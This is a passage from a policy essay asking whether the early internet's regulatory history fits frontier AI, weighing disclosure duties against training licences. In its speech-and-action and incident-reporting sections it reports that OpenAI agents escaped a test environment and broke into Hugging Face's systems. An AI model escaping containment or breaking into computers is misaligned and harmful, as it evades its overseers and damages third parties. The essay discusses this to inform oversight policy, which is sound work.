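The fourth premise is that frontier AI is similar enough to the internet for the internet's history to be a guide. The most obvious difference is that generative AI has spread even faster than the internet did in the 1990s. CCIA (2026) reports that three in five American adults were using it within three years of the first public release.

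The technology is also improving faster, partly because AI now helps to develop AI. In November, METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The report estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. If Congress responded to a problem noticed today as slowly as it did to trafficking advertisements, it would pass a law in 2036.

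Supporters of light regulation argue, as Magaziner did in 1997, that fast change is a reason to regulate less because rules soon become outdated. CCIA points out that a rule written for Deep Dream, an early image generator, might have suited DALL-E poorly, even though DALL-E appeared only six years later. This is a good reason not to regulate particular techniques, but a much weaker objection to rules about results. For example, a duty to report that a model has broken into another company's computers would make sense however the model worked.

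### A few developers instead of many websites

The Communications Decency Act applied to anyone who posted online, and thousands of companies sold internet access. Only a few companies train frontier models, and all of them are easy for officials to identify and can afford compliance staff. A rule limited to these companies would therefore be easier to enforce than the Act and less likely to silence small speakers.

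But rules written for today's leaders can protect them from competitors. Thierer quotes the warning that "paperwork favors the powerful". Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) makes the same argument about state privacy laws, whose fixed costs fall hardest on small firms. A rule that costs $5 million a year would take 0.05 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but it might take a start-up's whole budget. Market concentration rose just after Europe's privacy law took effect, which suggests the concern is real. Exempting smaller developers would remove most of the problem, since a start-up that can pay to train a frontier model can probably pay to document it.

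Regulation can also help new companies. In the a16z interview, Levin says the FCC "bent over backwards" to interpret the 1996 Telecommunications Act in favour of new competitors. It had also limited what local telephone companies could charge for connecting calls from mobile phones. Levin says AT&T introduced its single-rate mobile plan only after that decision, and that mobile phones then started to become a mass-market product. The FCC's rules helped newcomers because they mainly bound the established companies, and an AI rule could help newcomers in the same way.

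### Harms that nobody can undo

The internet's worst harms ruined or ended individual lives, but some AI researchers expect much worse from AI. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, write that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who has put the risk at 10 per cent over 20 years and, on another occasion, at above 50 per cent.

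Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, replies that there are better ways to manage the risks than shutting down innovation. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, calls the fear of "rogue synthetic minds" a panic matched only by the utopian hype about AI. Sinha argues that the language of superintelligence misdirects both public concern and the law.

Even a small chance that frontier AI could cause an irreversible disaster weakens the comparison with the internet. Waiting for evidence makes sense when the country can survive the first harms and learn from them. If the first harm could be permanent, waiting may give up the only chance to prevent it. This risk justifies some precautions for frontier AI that would have been excessive for websites.

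Not every precaution is justified, because delay also causes deaths. The R Street Institute notes that heart disease and cancer kill about 1.3 million people a year, and expects AI to help researchers find better drugs. A safety test that delays the most capable models by a few weeks is much easier to defend than a general halt that could hold up medical research for years.

### Warnings from the developers

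In the 1990s, internet companies warned Congress about regulation, not about their own products. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) argues that AI is different because the people building it are "sounding the loudest alarms". Baird writes that industries do not normally say their products could cause a catastrophe, and that the debate over whether government should act therefore "should be over".

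AI developers may benefit from the policies they ask for. Teachout points out in The Capitol Forum that AI companies have combined their warnings with requests for antitrust immunity and a ban on state enforcement. The companies also disagree with one another. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an industry self-regulator this summer and OpenAI's Sam Altman praised the idea, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

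A warning is more credible when the speaker gives something up to make it. Sinha mentions Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned publicly and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right. The warnings justify an investigation with access to the companies' internal evidence, but they do not show which rule to adopt.

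### Foreign rivalry

Foreign rivalry is the difference that most favours light regulation. GovCIO Media & Research's *White House AI Framework Revives Early Internet Governance Debates* observes that people saw the early internet mainly as a way to connect the world, whereas governments now treat AI as central to national security. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". If a rule slowed American developers and China took the lead, the damage could be far greater than losing a few websites to another country.

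A rule's effect on competition depends on how long it delays a model. In late 2025, the best closed models led the best open-weight ones by about three months. A licensing process that added six months to every American model could erase a lead of that size, while a requirement to publish a safety document would barely affect it.

Rivalry also creates reasons to regulate, because a leading model is worth stealing and racing developers may be tempted to postpone expensive security work. Tom Marlow, a technology executive, told GovCIO Media & Research that early internet products came out without proper security and that AI needs it from the start.

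### Speech and action

Many of the 1990s disputes were about words and pictures, which the First Amendment protects strongly. AI agents can also take actions. According to LawAI (2026), OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The First Amendment doesn't protect breaking into a computer, so *Reno* would be little obstacle to a rule about what agents may do.

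The line between speech and conduct is not always clear for AI. Chatbots mostly produce text, and an appeals court has held that source code is protected speech. A law that dictated the opinions in a chatbot's answers would probably face strict scrutiny. Congress therefore has more freedom to require secure test environments, or to limit what agents can do without permission, than to regulate the content of model outputs.

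### How much existing law covers

Supporters of a light touch also say that AI is already regulated. The R Street Institute points to 441 federal agencies and a large body of consumer and civil-rights law. This argument is strong for ordinary harms. For example, a lender that uses AI to discriminate is still breaking the law. Lawsuits over faulty products are also developing, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* calls product liability the dominant pattern in legal decisions about AI harm.

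Existing law is weaker for software failures. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, a 2023 analysis by Michael Frank, quotes two legal scholars who had found no court willing to treat a failure to write reasonably secure software as professional negligence. In the first American case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian, prosecutors charged the safety driver of the Uber test car and not the company.

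Liability also works mainly after someone has suffered harm, and no company could pay for a large enough disaster. Teachout answers in The Capitol Forum that the threat of liability prevents harm in advance, because investors will not fund products that carry too much legal risk. Recent spending suggests otherwise. According to R Street Institute, the largest American AI firms were on course to spend $400 billion in 2025, even though their own leaders had publicly warned of the danger for years. Investors may think the danger is small, or they may expect others to bear most of the loss.

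### The middle position

How well the internet precedent applies also depends on how quickly AI changes society. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a common view among AI-safety researchers that the internet took decades to change how people live, but superintelligence could bring a century of technological progress in a decade.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject both that view and the wish to keep existing institutions as they are. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will limit how fast it affects society. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, so the next step is to ask whether trials could be faster without becoming less safe. Narayanan and Kapoor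 had already classed the internet and electricity as "normal" technologies in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the internet is a fair guide to how slowly hospitals and companies will change. They still see a role for government, and want serious reform of institutions and much more work on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that controlling the models will be enough. They also see a growing gap between AI's results on tasks that are easy to check and its results on open-ended work. When they asked AI agents to do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

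The argument that bottlenecks will slow AI's spread is more convincing for beneficial uses than for harmful ones. A criminal can attack a hospital's computers without the kind of approval the hospital needs to use a new drug. Londono, who opposes heavy regulation, accepts in the Washington Examiner that the newest models could let even an amateur launch a large cyberattack. Some harms could therefore spread faster than most of the benefits, which makes resilience urgent.

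### A disclosure duty or a licence to train

These differences matter most when Congress chooses a specific rule. It could require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, as California and New York already do. A much stricter rule would require developers to get a licence, which an agency could refuse, before training a model above a set size.

Website privacy notices are the closest 1990s precedent for AI safety reports, and they worked badly because many left out important information and few customers had time to read them. Safety reports should work better because they can rely on a few dozen specialists in government, universities and rival companies, rather than millions of customers, to read them and object to what they find.

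The duty would have to be binding. In the CSIS analysis, Frank describes a federal programme for sharing cyber-threat information, in which many companies enrolled but few shared anything useful. By contrast, he credits an aviation programme with significantly improving safety. Airlines and manufacturers send incident reports to a non-profit, which circulates them anonymously. Compulsory notices about data breaches also seem to have helped a little. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues estimated in 2011 that state laws requiring these notices had reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 per cent.

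How a reporting rule defines an incident also matters. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the European reporting duty has important limits and that companies could leave events like the Hugging Face break-in unreported. Some evidence may also be unsafe to publish. Anthropic removed from the public assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. A regulator would therefore need a confidential version.

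A disclosure duty imposes little burden, is easy to repeal, and is a good way to learn about a technology while it is still possible to change it. Even Thierer accepts that Congress might consider "new transparency requirements". But disclosure alone cannot stop a developer from training a dangerous model.

A licence could, which is its main advantage. The R Street Institute wants Congress to block any licensing scheme for AI, and the history of the domestic internet supports its concern, since thousands of small providers could start up partly because they needed no federal licence. Technology licences can also go out of date. In the 1990s, officials were still limiting most encryption exports to 40-bit keys years after such keys had become easy to break.

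Export licences for computers are an even closer parallel, because a licence to train AI would probably depend on computing power. Officials measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second. The Clinton administration raised the licensing threshold for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia, from 7,000 in 1996 to 85,000 in January 2001. An AI agency would have to update its threshold at least as often, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. Otherwise it would spend its time on harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

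Licences do not always hold an industry back. In the a16z interview, Thierer praises the FCC for opening the mobile market, partly by auctioning licences to use radio frequencies. But those licences divided up a scarce resource, and officials did not have to judge whether a new product was safe.

The government has also begun to control model releases without a licensing law. *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* (Liccardo, 2026) describes a federal plan, quickly dropped, to bar the release of models that officials considered unsafe. After the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic, the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. A licensing law with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would be fairer than this informal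 control, and would answer the objection Judge Patel raised to encryption licences in 1996.

The 1990s provide much better evidence about the drawbacks of licensing than about its benefits, because no website threatened an irreversible disaster. The case for licensing AI has to rest on evidence about AI itself, such as test results and incident reports, and a disclosure duty would produce more of both. Congress could therefore require disclosure now and write licensing rules in advance, to take effect if the evidence showed a stated level of danger. That plan would fail if the first clear evidence were the disaster itself, so anyone who thinks that likely has good reason to want licensing immediately.
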